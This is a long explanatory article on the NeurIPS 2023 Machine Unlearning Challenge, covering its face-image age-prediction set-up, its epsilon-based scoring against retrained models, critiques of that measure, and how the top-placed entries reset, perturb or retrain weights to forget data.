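# The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge and Its Findings

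## What did the 2023 unlearning competition ask entrants to do?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge was, as far as its organisers knew, the first competition on the subject. Researchers from Google and several universities ran it in autumn 2023 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, as part of NeurIPS, a large yearly machine-learning conference. Entrants wrote code that takes a model trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces and makes it forget some of those people.

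### Forgetting, retraining and attacks

Removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting their records from a database, because training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in response to all the examples together. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the competition, describes tracing how a given subset of the data affected the weights, both accurately and efficiently, as an open problem. Privacy law gives developers some reason to solve it. *Machine Unlearning*, a slide deck on the competition by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, both of which let people request the erasure of their personal data. Developers may also want to remove examples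 that turn out to be mislabelled, outdated or harmful.

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both. The most direct way to honour a deletion request is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers treat this retrained model as the standard that unlearning should match because it is not trained on the forget set. Large models are expensive to train, so a company that receives deletion requests every week cannot retrain for each one. Retraining was still the usual reference point in late 2026, but *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out that two models can behave alike and have different training histories, so similar behaviour alone cannot establish which data a model was trained on.

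A model that has forgotten examples in this sense should treat them like examples it has never seen, many of which it may still classify correctly. The organisers' practice notebook, the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge's *unlearning CIFAR10.ipynb*, demonstrates this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. A model retrained without a tenth of the training photographs still classified 88.2% of the missing ones correctly, about the same as the original model's accuracy on test photographs (88.3%). An unlearning algorithm that reduced that figure to zero would have gone too far, and the strange errors would reveal that somebody had tampered with the model.

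A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that such attacks work because models that fit their training data too closely behave differently on it than on new data. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) point out in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* that even after a company deletes someone's data from its database, an attacker may still be able to infer that the company trained on it.

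The practice notebook includes a simple attack of this kind. It computes the model's loss on each photograph, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label, and then looks for a cut-off that separates forget-set photographs from test photographs. Guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 57.9% of the time on the original model, 51.2% after a short attempt at unlearning and 50.2% on the retrained model. The short attempt's result was close to the retrained model's, but this is weak evidence of successful unlearning because the attack barely beat guessing even on the original model, which had forgotten nothing. The notebook includes a warning that the competition would score entrants by a different method.

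### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces models that are statistically indistinguishable from retrained ones. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is full or partial retraining. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a design in which the developer splits the training data into shards in advance and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted examples. This avoids no retraining if every shard held some of those examples, and Triantafillou and colleagues add that such combinations of models may be less useful than other architectures.

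Approximate unlearning modifies the original model, using little compute, so that it resembles a retrained one, usually without proof that it does. Some methods have proofs, but mostly for convex problems, where every local minimum of the training error is also a global minimum, which is not generally true of deep networks. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, used membership inference to set a lower bound on epsilon (ε), which measures how well the best attack can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones, with 0 meaning that it cannot. The bound was very small for methods with a proven guarantee but regularly in the tens or higher for heuristic methods.

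A developer could instead train the original model with differential privacy, which formally limits how much any single example can affect it. If the guarantee were strong enough and covered the whole forget set, the developer would not need to change the model after a deletion request. The organisers considered this more than the problem needs. It limits the influence of every example, including those nobody wants to remove, which usually makes the model less accurate.

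The competition was about approximate unlearning. Its organisers raised the idea of asking entrants to prove a bound on ε, and the question of how anyone would check the derivations. They chose to measure forgetting by experiment instead.

### Two aims

By 2023 there were many approximate unlearning methods but no agreed way to compare them. Some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, some the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. Pedregosa and Triantafillou thought this inconsistency was holding the field back. The organisers wanted the competition to draw attention to the problem, produce better algorithms, and establish a common, rigorous way to evaluate them. They regarded the work on evaluation as research in its own right. Measuring what remains of training data after unlearning requires a way to measure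 that data's influence on a model.

The competition programme of NeurIPS (2023) lists fourteen organisers. Eleni Triantafillou and Fabian Pedregosa, both of Google DeepMind, represented the group publicly. The others came from Google, the universities of Warwick, Montreal, Barcelona and Paris-Saclay, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### The faces and the model

In the competition's scenario, a developer has trained an age predictor on face images, and some of the people pictured then ask the developer to delete their data. The images came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset that two of the organisers, Jun Wan and Sergio Escalera, had helped to build for teaching face-recognition systems to tell a live face from a fake. It covers 1,000 people, who, according to *A Dataset and Benchmark for Large-scale Multi-modal Face Anti-spoofing* (2018), are all Chinese and range in age from 20 to over 70,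 with about half in their twenties.

Each image had one of ten age-group labels. The organisers trained the original model, a fairly small, standard image-recognition network called ResNet-18, for 30 epochs (passes through the training images). It classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images correctly.

The forget set held about 2% of the training images. The organisers put all of each person's images in either the forget set or the retain set, as the scenario more or less required. If half of someone's images had stayed in the retain set, the retrained model would still have learned from that face and would not have been a clean standard for forgetting the person.

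The age groups were very uneven in size, with class 0 by far the most common, so the organisers weighted errors during training according to how frequent each group was. The retain set had the same uneven mix as the full training data, but the forget set contained people from only two age groups, the vast majority from class 0. An entry's score is therefore not direct evidence of how well it would forget somebody from a rare age group. This limitation matters because deletion requests can come from anyone.

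The skew would also distort the results of an attack like the one in the practice notebook, because forget-set and test images would differ in the subjects' ages as well as in training-set membership. The official evaluation avoided this problem by comparing the outputs of unlearned and retrained models on the same forget-set images.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Entrants submitted a Python notebook containing an unlearning function. The function took the original model, the retain set, the forget set and some held-out validation images, and returned an unlearned model. Kaggle ran the function on its own machines, using images and models that entrants could not access. In an ordinary Kaggle contest, entrants download a dataset and submit predictions.

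Hiding the data prevented entrants from spending days retraining models at home and then submitting the finished weights as the output of a fast "unlearning" algorithm. It also made algorithms harder to test. In *Hidden dataset*, Mai (2023), an entrant, asked how to test an algorithm without data, and Triantafillou described two options. Entrants could submit notebooks and see what happened, but they were limited to five a day and the error messages were not always helpful. They could also debug offline on another dataset, but their conclusions might not transfer to the hidden face images.

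*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (August 2023) described the general form of the score as a measure of forgetting multiplied by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's. The organisers withheld the specific attacks used to measure forgetting and the function that converted a model's outputs into the number to which the attacks were applied. Entrants who knew these details could have built methods that defeated only those attacks, and the organisers wanted algorithms that would also hold up under a different test.

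Each submission had to unlearn 512 times within eight hours, which leaves about 56 seconds per run. Triantafillou (2023), in *Competition launched!*, explained that all 512 runs used the same forget and retain sets. The runs were repeated because random starting weights and the random order of the images make both retraining and unlearning produce a slightly different model each time. The organisers therefore compared a population of unlearned models with a population of retrained ones.

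The time limit forced entries to be efficient. Unlearning generally forgets less well than retraining, so it is only worth using if it is much faster. The organisers rejected any entry that took more than about 20% of the time needed for retraining (their slides give 10%), however well it forgot. These figures imply that a full retraining took between five and ten minutes. A model that quick to retrain doesn't need unlearning, but its small size made the contest possible, because the organisers had to produce hundreds of retrained models to compare the entries with.

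The competition had two leaderboards. Entrants saw their scores on the public one during the competition and adjusted their methods to raise them. After a few months of this, a method may suit one particular forget set and no other. To decide the prizes, the organisers reran the entries on a private split of the same dataset, made by the same procedure with a new random seed. This guards against methods that did well by luck on one set of people, but not against methods that only work on this kind of data or network.

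Entrants also had no record of how the original model had been trained. In *Training History Availability for Unlearning*, Van Waerebeke (2023) objected that some published methods need this record, for instance to continue from an earlier saved version of the model. He also objected that a real developer could easily keep one. Triantafillou agreed that the set-up excluded such methods and defended it as a starting point for a first competition. The set-up also excluded sharding, because a developer has to split the data before training begins.

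### Dates, turnout and prizes

The organisers announced the competition in June 2023 and planned to run it from mid-July to mid-September. At the end of July, *An update on the start date of the competition* (Pedregosa, 2023) told entrants that "legal issues" were slowing the launch. Submissions opened on 11 September. The competition ended on 30 November according to the organisers' report, while the launch announcement had set a submission deadline of 27 November.

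The competition had 1,338 participants from 72 countries, who made 1,923 submissions. It was the first competition for 500 of the participants, and 44 of those 500 finished in the top 100. The number of teams differs between sources. It is 1,121 in the body of the report, "nearly 1,200" in its abstract, and 1,188 in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, a page by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, whose team placed highly.

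Seven teams won prizes of $10,000, $9,000, $8,000, $7,000, $6,000, $5,000 and $5,000, totalling $50,000, according to *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* by toshi_k (2024), a member of the fifth-placed team. The competition did not award the points and medals that count towards a user's rank on Kaggle, and the day after the launch one entrant predicted that this would drastically reduce participation.

### The method to beat

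The organisers gave entrants a simple fine-tuning baseline. It trains the original model for one more epoch on the retain set, at a low learning rate of 0.001, and does not use the forget set. Any forgetting comes from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from examples that no longer appear in training.

Ahn and colleagues report a score of about 0.046 for this baseline, on a scale where a model that matched retraining would score 1. Despite the low score, toshi_k found the baseline surprisingly strong, and found that the most natural extension, training for two epochs or more, made the score worse. One of the organisers' fears was that the problem would be too hard and nobody would beat the baseline, as had happened in other competitions. About 40% of the leaderboard scored above it.

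## How was forgetting measured, and how reliable is the measure?

To score an entry, the organisers used the outputs of about a thousand models to estimate how far it fell short of a formal definition of successful unlearning, then adjusted the result for accuracy. The fine-tuning baseline scored 0.046.

### The definition

Retraining and unlearning each produce a distribution of possible models, some more likely than others. The organisers define unlearning as successful to the extent that its distribution is close to the one from retraining.

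Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. A(D∖S) is then a retrained model and U(A(D), S, D) an unlearned one. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words, no property of a model is more than e^ε times as likely after retraining as after unlearning, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. The organisers fixed δ at one small value and compared algorithms by their ε.

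The inequality comes from differential privacy, which requires it to hold for models trained on any two datasets that differ in one example or, in a stricter version, in a group of examples. Earlier definitions of unlearning were similarly demanding and covered the worst dataset and forget set an adversary could choose. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's 2023 evaluation document acknowledges that its version is weaker because it covers only one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. A small ε for the people in that forget set therefore doesn't guarantee a small ε for the next group who ask for deletion.

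Nobody can check the inequality for every possible set of models. The organisers instead estimated ε from the mistakes of an attacker who receives a model and guesses whether it is unlearned or retrained. Call the share of retrained models that the attacker takes for unlearned ones the false positive rate (FPR), and the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones the false negative rate (FNR). If the definition holds with small ε and δ, no attacker can make both rates small, however much computing power it has. An attacker's actual rates therefore give an estimate:

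ε = the larger of ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR]

If the rates are 0.1 and 0.2 and δ is close to 0, the first expression is ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50 and the second is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so ε is the larger value, 2.08. The ratio in the second expression is 8 because the attacker labels about 80% of the unlearned models "unlearned" and 10% of the retrained ones.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) frames unlearning in much the same way, as a game in which an adversary tries to tell an unlearned model from a control model. The game is modelled on security definitions in cryptography.

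### From a thousand models to one score

The organisers compared the models' outputs on the forget-set images. An attacker could in principle compare the models' weights instead, but there are millions of them, and distances between weights are hard to interpret. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that many networks still compute the same function after their internal units are reordered, so two models can behave identically and have very different weights.

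The organizers also computed a separate ε for each image. Some faces are harder to classify than others, so the models' outputs fall in a different range for each. Pooling the images would have mixed these differences with the difference between unlearned and retrained models.

For each image, 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained models each assigned a probability p to the correct age group. The organisers applied a logit transformation, ln[p/(1 − p)], which spreads out values clustered near 1 and makes their distribution more like a bell curve. They then used attacks to try to distinguish the unlearned models' 512 values from the retrained models' 512.

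A single-threshold attack picks a cut-off and assigns every value above it to whichever set has the higher median. A double-threshold attack picks two cut-offs and assigns the values between them to the more sharply peaked set. Triantafillou and colleagues found the double-threshold attacks necessary because some unlearning algorithms produce outputs that are centred in about the right place but vary too little or too much, which no single cut-off separates well. The organisers tried many cut-offs of both kinds and kept the attack with the highest ε, since a weak attack can fail even when the model has not forgotten the data.

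Each image then earns points according to which 0.5-wide bin its ε falls in. An ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, an ε from 0.5 up to 1 earns half a point, and the points halve again with each further bin. With the bins numbered from 1, as in the 2023 document, bin n earns 2/2ⁿ points. The ε of 2.08 in the example falls in the fifth bin and earns 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. The formula printed in the 2024 report numbers the bins from 0, which, if taken literally, would double every image's points and allow a perfect score of 2. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so ε cannot exceed about 6.2 unless the separation is perfect. The scale therefore stops at 6.5, after 13 bins.

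Forgetting quality, F, is the average number of points over the forget set. The final score is

F × (retain accuracy of unlearned models / retain accuracy of retrained models) × (test accuracy of unlearned models / test accuracy of retrained models)

An entry with an F of 0.0625 whose models kept 98% of the retrained models' retain accuracy and 95% of their test accuracy would score 0.058. The baseline scored 0.046, about what an entry would get if every image had an ε near 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. At that ε, the strongest attack's result would be about twelve times as likely for one kind of model, unlearned or retrained, as for the other.

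This procedure is most similar to U-LiRA, which adapts a privacy attack called LiRA. LiRA trains many models with and without a given example, fits a bell curve to the outputs in each case, and calculates which curve makes an observed output more likely. U-LiRA does the same for models that have unlearned the example and models that never saw it. The organisers' attacks also treat each example separately, but use cut-offs instead of fitted curves.

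Hayes and colleagues compared such per-example attacks with the attacks more common in unlearning papers, which apply a single rule, such as the practice notebook's loss cut-off, to every example. The per-example attacks were much stronger and reduced or removed the privacy protection that earlier papers had reported for several unlearning methods. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* extends U-LiRA to language models and also finds that an attacker can detect supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence. The competition's score was therefore much stricter than most measures the field used in 2023.

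### Could even a retrained model score 1?

A perfect unlearning algorithm would score 1 in theory but probably not in practice, because 512 models give only a rough estimate of a distribution, especially at its tails. Scoring one batch of retrained models against another would test this. Neither the 2023 document nor the 2024 report gives such a score, but the formula allows a rough calculation.

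With δ negligible, ε is the logarithm of a ratio of counts. If two values from one set and one value from the other lie above a cut-off, the ratio is 2 and ε is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which limits the image to half a point. If both sets came from retrained models, only chance would determine the order of the values. About half the time, the set with the higher median would supply at least two of the three highest values, and some cut-off near the top would give a ratio of 2 or more. About half the time, the other set would supply at least two of the three lowest values, and a cut-off near the bottom would have the same effect. At least one of these should happen for roughly three images in four. The average score would then be at most about 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63, and the double-threshold attacks would lower it further. This calculation assumes cut-offs fine enough to fall between any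 two neighbouring values. A coarser search would lower the average less.

Triantafillou and colleagues tested for a version of this problem, which they call overfitting the attacker. The normal procedure uses the same models to choose a cut-off and to measure how well it works, so a cut-off can look good by luck. They instead chose cut-offs on one batch of 1,024 models of each kind and measured the error rates on a fresh batch, after smoothing the fresh batch's distributions so that no rate would be exactly zero. F rose for the algorithms they tested, as expected if the cut-offs had looked good partly by luck, but the rise was not severe and the ranking did not change. Larger fresh batches gave slightly lower values of F, but the differences were well within the margins of error and the ranking again stayed the same.

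The score seems sound for ranking algorithms, but its absolute value is harder to interpret. An F of 0.3, for example, does not mean "30% forgotten".

### How many models does a fair test need?

The competition used the version of the test that needed the least computation. All 512 of an entry's unlearned models started from the same original model, and the organisers computed F once. For the report, they compared this with more careful versions, using N = 1,024 models of each kind per estimate and E = 20 repeated estimates to obtain margins of error.

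| Version | Original models to train | Retrained models to train | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | Fresh models for each of the 20 estimates |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | Each estimate draws 1,024 of each kind, with replacement, from one pool |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | The same trained models serve all 20 estimates; only unlearning is run again |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | As above, but all unlearning starts from a single original model |
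| Competition (Reuse-N-1 with N = 512, E = 1) | 1 | 512 | One estimate |

"Full" is the statistically correct version because its 20 estimates are independent. Reuse-N-N gave similar values of F and the same ranking with a twentieth of the training. Bootstrapping also came close to Full with a pool of 8,192, but less so with smaller pools. Drawing from the pool more often did not help.

Reuse-N-1 was the exception, giving too low an F to Fanchuan, the winning entry. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that this happened because Fanchuan is the most deterministic of the leading methods and adds no noise of its own. Starting from a single original model, it may produce unlearned models that are too alike to cover the range of retrained ones, especially if that original model is an unlucky choice. A real developer, however, has only one original model, so the competition's version of the test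 is closer to practice, even though it is a worse estimate of the quantity in the definition.

At five to ten minutes per retraining, the 40,960 trainings in the Full version would occupy one of Kaggle's machines for roughly five to nine months. Even the competition's version needs 512 retrained models, and a developer with enough compute to retrain 512 times could retrain once and skip unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking an unlearned model takes much more compute than retraining. An algorithm could instead be tested thoroughly once and then trusted on later requests, but they accept this only if there is strong evidence that its performance does not change unexpectedly on new forget sets and new data.

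Other measures of forgetting can also require a lot of computation. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation that used a LiRA-style attack. It involved training 256 models and running unlearning 10,000 times on each, or more than 2.5 million runs for every algorithm. They suggest a weaker variant of the attack that needs only one unlearning run.

### Averages and judgement calls

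F is an average, so very different results can produce the same score. If an algorithm forgets half the images almost perfectly and leaves the other half completely exposed, F is about 0.5. If it brings every image to an ε of 0.7, F is also about 0.5. Grimes and colleagues argue that people who have no guarantee of privacy care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves. The researchers reuse the competition's per-example ε but report its whole distribution.

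The halving of points makes the problem worse, because it gives entrants who want a high score almost no reason to help the worst-protected people. Cutting one image's ε from 6 to 3 raises its points from 0.0002 to 0.016, whereas cutting another's from 1.2 to 0.4 raises them from 0.25 to 1.

The organisers considered using the highest ε in the forget set instead, but thought it would be too pessimistic and would fail to distinguish between algorithms, many of which are about equally bad in the worst case. The report's later analysis supports the second point. When the organisers added up each image's ε across twelve unlearning methods, some images came close to the maximum possible total, meaning that every method failed on them. This is also a reason to publish the worst cases alongside the average, since F alone does not show them.

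F also excludes the retain set, which affects the score only through accuracy, so an entry could increase the privacy leakage of retained examples without lowering its score. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading unlearning algorithms of the time increased leakage for more than half of the retained training examples.

If an attack makes no mistakes of either kind, the organisers set ε to infinity. If exactly one of its two error rates is zero, they discard the attack because they assume the zero results from having too few models. That assumption is sometimes wrong, and the rule can then discard a serious threat, such as an attack that recognises 30% of the unlearned models and never mislabels a retrained one. The harm is probably limited, because a slightly looser cut-off that mislabels one retrained model in 512 still gives an ε of about 5. The organisers call their attacks imperfect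 and invite others to replace them. They used no more than two thresholds because more complicated rules might overfit the sample.

The resulting ε is also an estimate that could be too high or too low. It may be too low because a better attack might find a larger difference, but keeping the largest of many noisy estimates pushes it up. The 2023 document describes how confidence limits on the error rates would turn the estimate into a proper lower bound, and gives efficiency as the reason for not using them routinely.

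### Different from retrained, or still remembering?

In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) question the definition itself, because a model can differ from the retrained ones without remembering anything about the forget set. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, removed ten random images as the forget set, and applied sensitive statistical tests for any difference between two distributions of models. Some of the models they tested had nothing to forget because they were retrained from scratch without those images, but their training used a different batch size (the number of images processed before each weight update) or half as many steps.

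With ε set to 0, most of the tests always flagged models retrained with fewer steps or a different batch size. With ε set to 0.1, the test still flagged the models with fewer steps in every trial and those with the different batch size in 40% of trials. It never flagged models unlearned by a simple method that trains on random labels. On this evidence, a model that was actually retrained can look worse than one that was only approximately unlearned.

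Ribero and colleagues propose a test that compares three groups of models to determine whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained ones or to the original ones. Both kinds of retrained model passed, as did the random-label method, while fine-tuning and two other methods failed every time. The test solves the problem of false alarms, but an algorithm would pass after moving only slightly more than halfway from the original models to the retrained ones.

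The same ambiguity affects the competition. Every entry trains its models differently from the retrained ones, so a large ε may mean that the models retain information about the faces they were meant to forget, or it may only reflect the difference in training. A small ε is more informative, because it means the attacks found little difference of any kind. Ribero and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Yu and colleagues that gradient-based unlearning cannot match retraining if it does not account for the path the original training took. The competition withheld the training history from entrants, so by that result, gradient-based entries could not have achieved a perfect score, even without sampling noise.

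Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) also compare unlearned models with retrained ones in *Attribute-to-Delete*, but their calculation is simpler. Their measure, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), is based on a model's margin on an image, which is a number for how strongly the model favours the correct class. KLoM is a standard distance between the margin distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, with 0 as a perfect match. It needs no attacks, thresholds or bins. They used 100 models of each kind and reported the 95th percentile separately for forget, retain and validation images, which shows both the badly handled examples and the damage to other people's data.

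Georgiev and colleagues also identify a flaw in U-LiRA that KLoM avoids. An algorithm that turned the model into a random guesser would pass U-LiRA, because a random guesser's outputs do not differ systematically between forgotten and unseen examples. The competition's score avoids the flaw too, because it compares outputs with those of working retrained models and then multiplies by accuracy. KLoM's reference models can be any useful models that never depended on the forget set, even if they were not trained with the original recipe. This flexibility could help answer Ribero and colleagues' objection, though Georgiev and colleagues use ordinary retraining by default.

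The competition's score has had some limited use since. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, used it to test whether a developer can skip unlearning examples that barely influenced the model. On CIFAR-10, the winning Fanchuan method had an F of 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 after they dropped the 60% of examples with the least influence. They concluded that the omission did no discernible harm.

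But Kleiman and colleagues used only 20 pairs of models. With so few, the largest finite ε is ln 19 ≈ 2.9, which earns 0.031 points under the original bins. If they kept those bins, an average of 0.019 means that some attack perfectly separated the 20 unlearned models from the 20 retrained ones on at least 39% of the images. The score was already close to its floor, so it could hardly have detected any harm. It is also not comparable with the competition's leaderboard scores, which came from 512 models of each kind and a different dataset. The team used CIFAR because CASIA-SURF, the competition's face dataset, is no longer available for free.

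## How did the winning methods work?

Most of the top entries first remove what they can of the forget set's influence from the trained model, then restore the accuracy lost in the process. Triantafillou and colleagues call these steps the erase phase and the repair phase.

Retraining is the extreme case of this pattern. It replaces every weight with a random value and trains for 30 epochs on the retain set. Entrants had at most about a fifth of the time retraining takes, so they kept part of the trained network and repaired it for a few epochs. The fine-tuning baseline is the opposite extreme, with no erase phase and one epoch of repair.

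The phases overlap. Training on the retain set restores accuracy, but it also erases through catastrophic forgetting, as the baseline does. *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that repair can also undo forgetting. Forgotten and retained images share features, so training on the retained images may bring back some of what the model knew about the forgotten ones. The organisers classified each step by what they considered its main purpose.

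They analysed seven of the eight highest-placed entries, leaving out fifth place because they could not reproduce it.

| Place | Entry | Erase phase | Repair phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | Push predictions on the forget set towards uniform, then away from outputs on the retain set | Cross-entropy on the retain set, alternating with the second erase step |
| 2 | Kookmin | Reset 30% of convolutional weights, chosen by their gradients | Cross-entropy on the retain set, with smaller steps for the convolutional weights not reset |
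| 3 | Seif | Add noise to convolutional weights | Cross-entropy on the retain set, weighted towards the commonest age group |
| 4 | Sebastian | Reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude | Class-weighted cross-entropy on the retain set, plus a term that keeps the model's confidence near the original's |
| 6 | Amnesiacs | Reset the first and last layers | Copy the original model's predictions on validation images, then cross-entropy plus copying on the retain set |
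| 7 | Sun | Reset the last layer and add noise to random layers | Cross-entropy on the retain set |
| 8 | Forget | Reset random layers, in cycles | Squared difference from the original model's outputs on noisy retain-set images |

Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for a classifier. The convolutional layers, which make up most of a ResNet-18, detect patterns in patches of the image. The last layer turns those patterns into a score for each age group.

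Of these seven, only Fanchuan and Kookmin use the forget set. Like retraining, the other five work without it, but they cannot target the weights that matter most for the people in the forget set. They therefore have to damage the model more or less indiscriminately and rely on the repair phase to restore only what the retain set supports.

### Resetting weights

The Kookmin team's method resets the weights whose loss gradients on the retain set and the forget set are similar. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and training moves the weight in the opposite direction. If a weight has a gradient of 0.50 on the retain set and 0.48 on the forget set, a training step that lowers the loss on retained faces also lowers it on forgotten faces, so without the reset, the repair phase would keep teaching the model what it is supposed to forget. If the gradient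 on the forget set were −0.40, the same step would raise the loss on forgotten faces.

The team's own account, in the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, and the organisers' report give enough detail to write the algorithm in outline:

1. Draw a random sample from the retain set with as many images as the forget set.
2. For each convolutional weight, add up the gradient of the loss over the retain sample and subtract the gradient over the forget set.
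3. Rank the convolutional weights by the absolute value of this difference, and give the 30% with the smallest values new random values.
4. Train on the retain set with cross-entropy for five epochs. Raise the learning rate from 0.00033 to 0.001 over the first three and lower it to 0.00033 again over the last two.
5. During this training, multiply the gradients of the convolutional weights that were not reset by 0.1, so that they change only slowly.

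A weakness of the ranking in step 3 is that a difference near zero can mean either that the two gradients agree or that both are tiny because the weight hardly matters to either group. The method presumably resets many weights that hardly matter, which would do little good or harm. Lee and colleagues, also at Kookmin University, later compared the distributions of the two gradients instead of subtracting one from the other.

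Sebastian Oleszko's entry looks far more drastic. It ranks the weights in the convolutional and last layers by magnitude, resets the smallest 99% to PyTorch's default random starting values, and sets biases to zero. Oleszko found that a model can recover most of its performance even after a reset this large, although the submitted version trained for only 3.2 epochs afterwards. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that reimplemented the leading entries, describes a further step in which the algorithm converts the finished weights to half-precision numbers, which store fewer digits.

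Oleszko's repair loss includes an unusual term, the squared difference between the new model's entropy and the original model's on each retain-set image. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. With ten age groups, it ranges from 0, when one group has all the probability, to ln 10 ≈ 2.3, when all groups have equal probability. A hastily repaired network may predict the right age group with the wrong degree of confidence. This would reduce its accuracy only slightly but its forgetting quality considerably, because the competition's attacks use confidence. The original model's entropy is a reasonable target because the original model and a retrained model have both been trained on the retain set.

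The Amnesiacs reset only the first convolutional layer and the last layer, reasoning that the first affects every later layer and the last determines the output. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, these two layers also differed most in direction between a model trained on all the data and one trained from scratch on a smaller subset. To repair the reset model, they first used distillation, training it for three epochs to copy the original model's predictions on the validation images. The loss was KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then trained it for three epochs on the retain set, using cross-entropy plus a symmetric form of KL divergence. Distillation recovers accuracy quickly, but the repaired model could pick up traces of the forget set, because that set helped shape the original model's predictions even on images outside the training data.

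Team Forget (Ahn, Lee and colleagues), which describes its entry on its own page, also uses the original model's outputs. It resets a random selection of layers, trains the network to reproduce the original's outputs on slightly noisy retain-set images, and then repeats both steps with a new selection, for three or four cycles in total. (One sentence in the organisers' appendix gives the forget set instead, but the formula beside it and the team's own account both give the retain set.) Each cycle draws six layers with replacement from a pool that omits the last layer and the projection shortcuts, which are small layers that adjust the size of a signal when it skips part of the network. Leaving the last layer out of the pool raised the score from 0.0856 to 0.0926, and leaving out the shortcuts as well raised it to 0.0969. The Amnesiacs and Sun both reset the last layer and still placed higher,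 so leaving it out may help only with this particular combination of steps.

### Adding noise

Adding a random number to a weight obscures its old value without discarding it. Seif Eddine Achour called this technique "vision confusion" and the repair that follows "vision reconstitution". Adding the noise takes almost no time, leaving nearly the whole time budget for repair. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Triantafillou and colleagues say it is added to the convolutional weights. Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025), who reran the leading entries in *An experimental study to compare the performance of machine unlearning methods*, say it is added only to the convolutional layer nearest the input. The two versions would damage the network by very different amounts, so anyone reproducing the method should check the submitted code.

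Achour's algorithm then trains for four epochs, adding much less noise (standard deviation 0.005) before the last one. The loss gives images from the most common age group a weight of 1 and all others 0.05, so batches with many images from that group change the model more. Most of the forget set belongs to the same group, so the weighting may help by focusing this training on the kind of face used for scoring.

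Jiaxi Sun's method first resets the last layer. Then, before each of several epochs, it picks nine layers at random and adds noise to them, and during the epoch it trains only those layers on the retain set. It ends with a few epochs of ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. According to Sun, the noise helps the network forget, and the random choice of layers makes the resulting models more diverse.

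### Changing the predictions

Fanchuan, the winner, trains the model without first altering its weights. The algorithm goes through the forget set once, minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions and a uniform distribution, so that its age predictions for the forgotten people become uncertain.

This step alone would imitate retraining poorly. The organisers' retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget-set images correctly, so a model that was unsure about all of them would be easy to recognise. The remaining steps have to make the predictions plausible again. In each of eight rounds, the algorithm makes a pass over the forget set, which pushes the model's outputs there away from its outputs on randomly drawn retain-set images, and then trains on the retain set for one epoch with ordinary cross-entropy loss. The team increased the batch size from 64 images to 258 so that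 eight rounds would fit into the time limit instead of six.

The fifth-placed team, toshi_k and marvelworld, used one method of each sort. One transposes every convolutional filter, flipping its small grid of weights along the diagonal, and then trains on the retain set. The flip disrupts the network but preserves the values in each filter, so training can reuse them. The other method trains on invented labels to try to reproduce the mistakes of retrained models, which are sometimes confidently wrong about the forgotten faces. The final submission's 512 models, 246 from one method and 266 from the other, earned a private score of 0.0785. The team said that mixing the methods made its result more stable.

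### Swapping one entry's repair phase into another

If the two phases were independent, one could combine the best erase phase with the best repair phase. Triantafillou and colleagues tried a small version of this by replacing the plain cross-entropy in Fanchuan's and Kookmin's repair phases with Achour's weighted version. They adjusted the learning rates to keep the average step size the same, but retuned nothing else.

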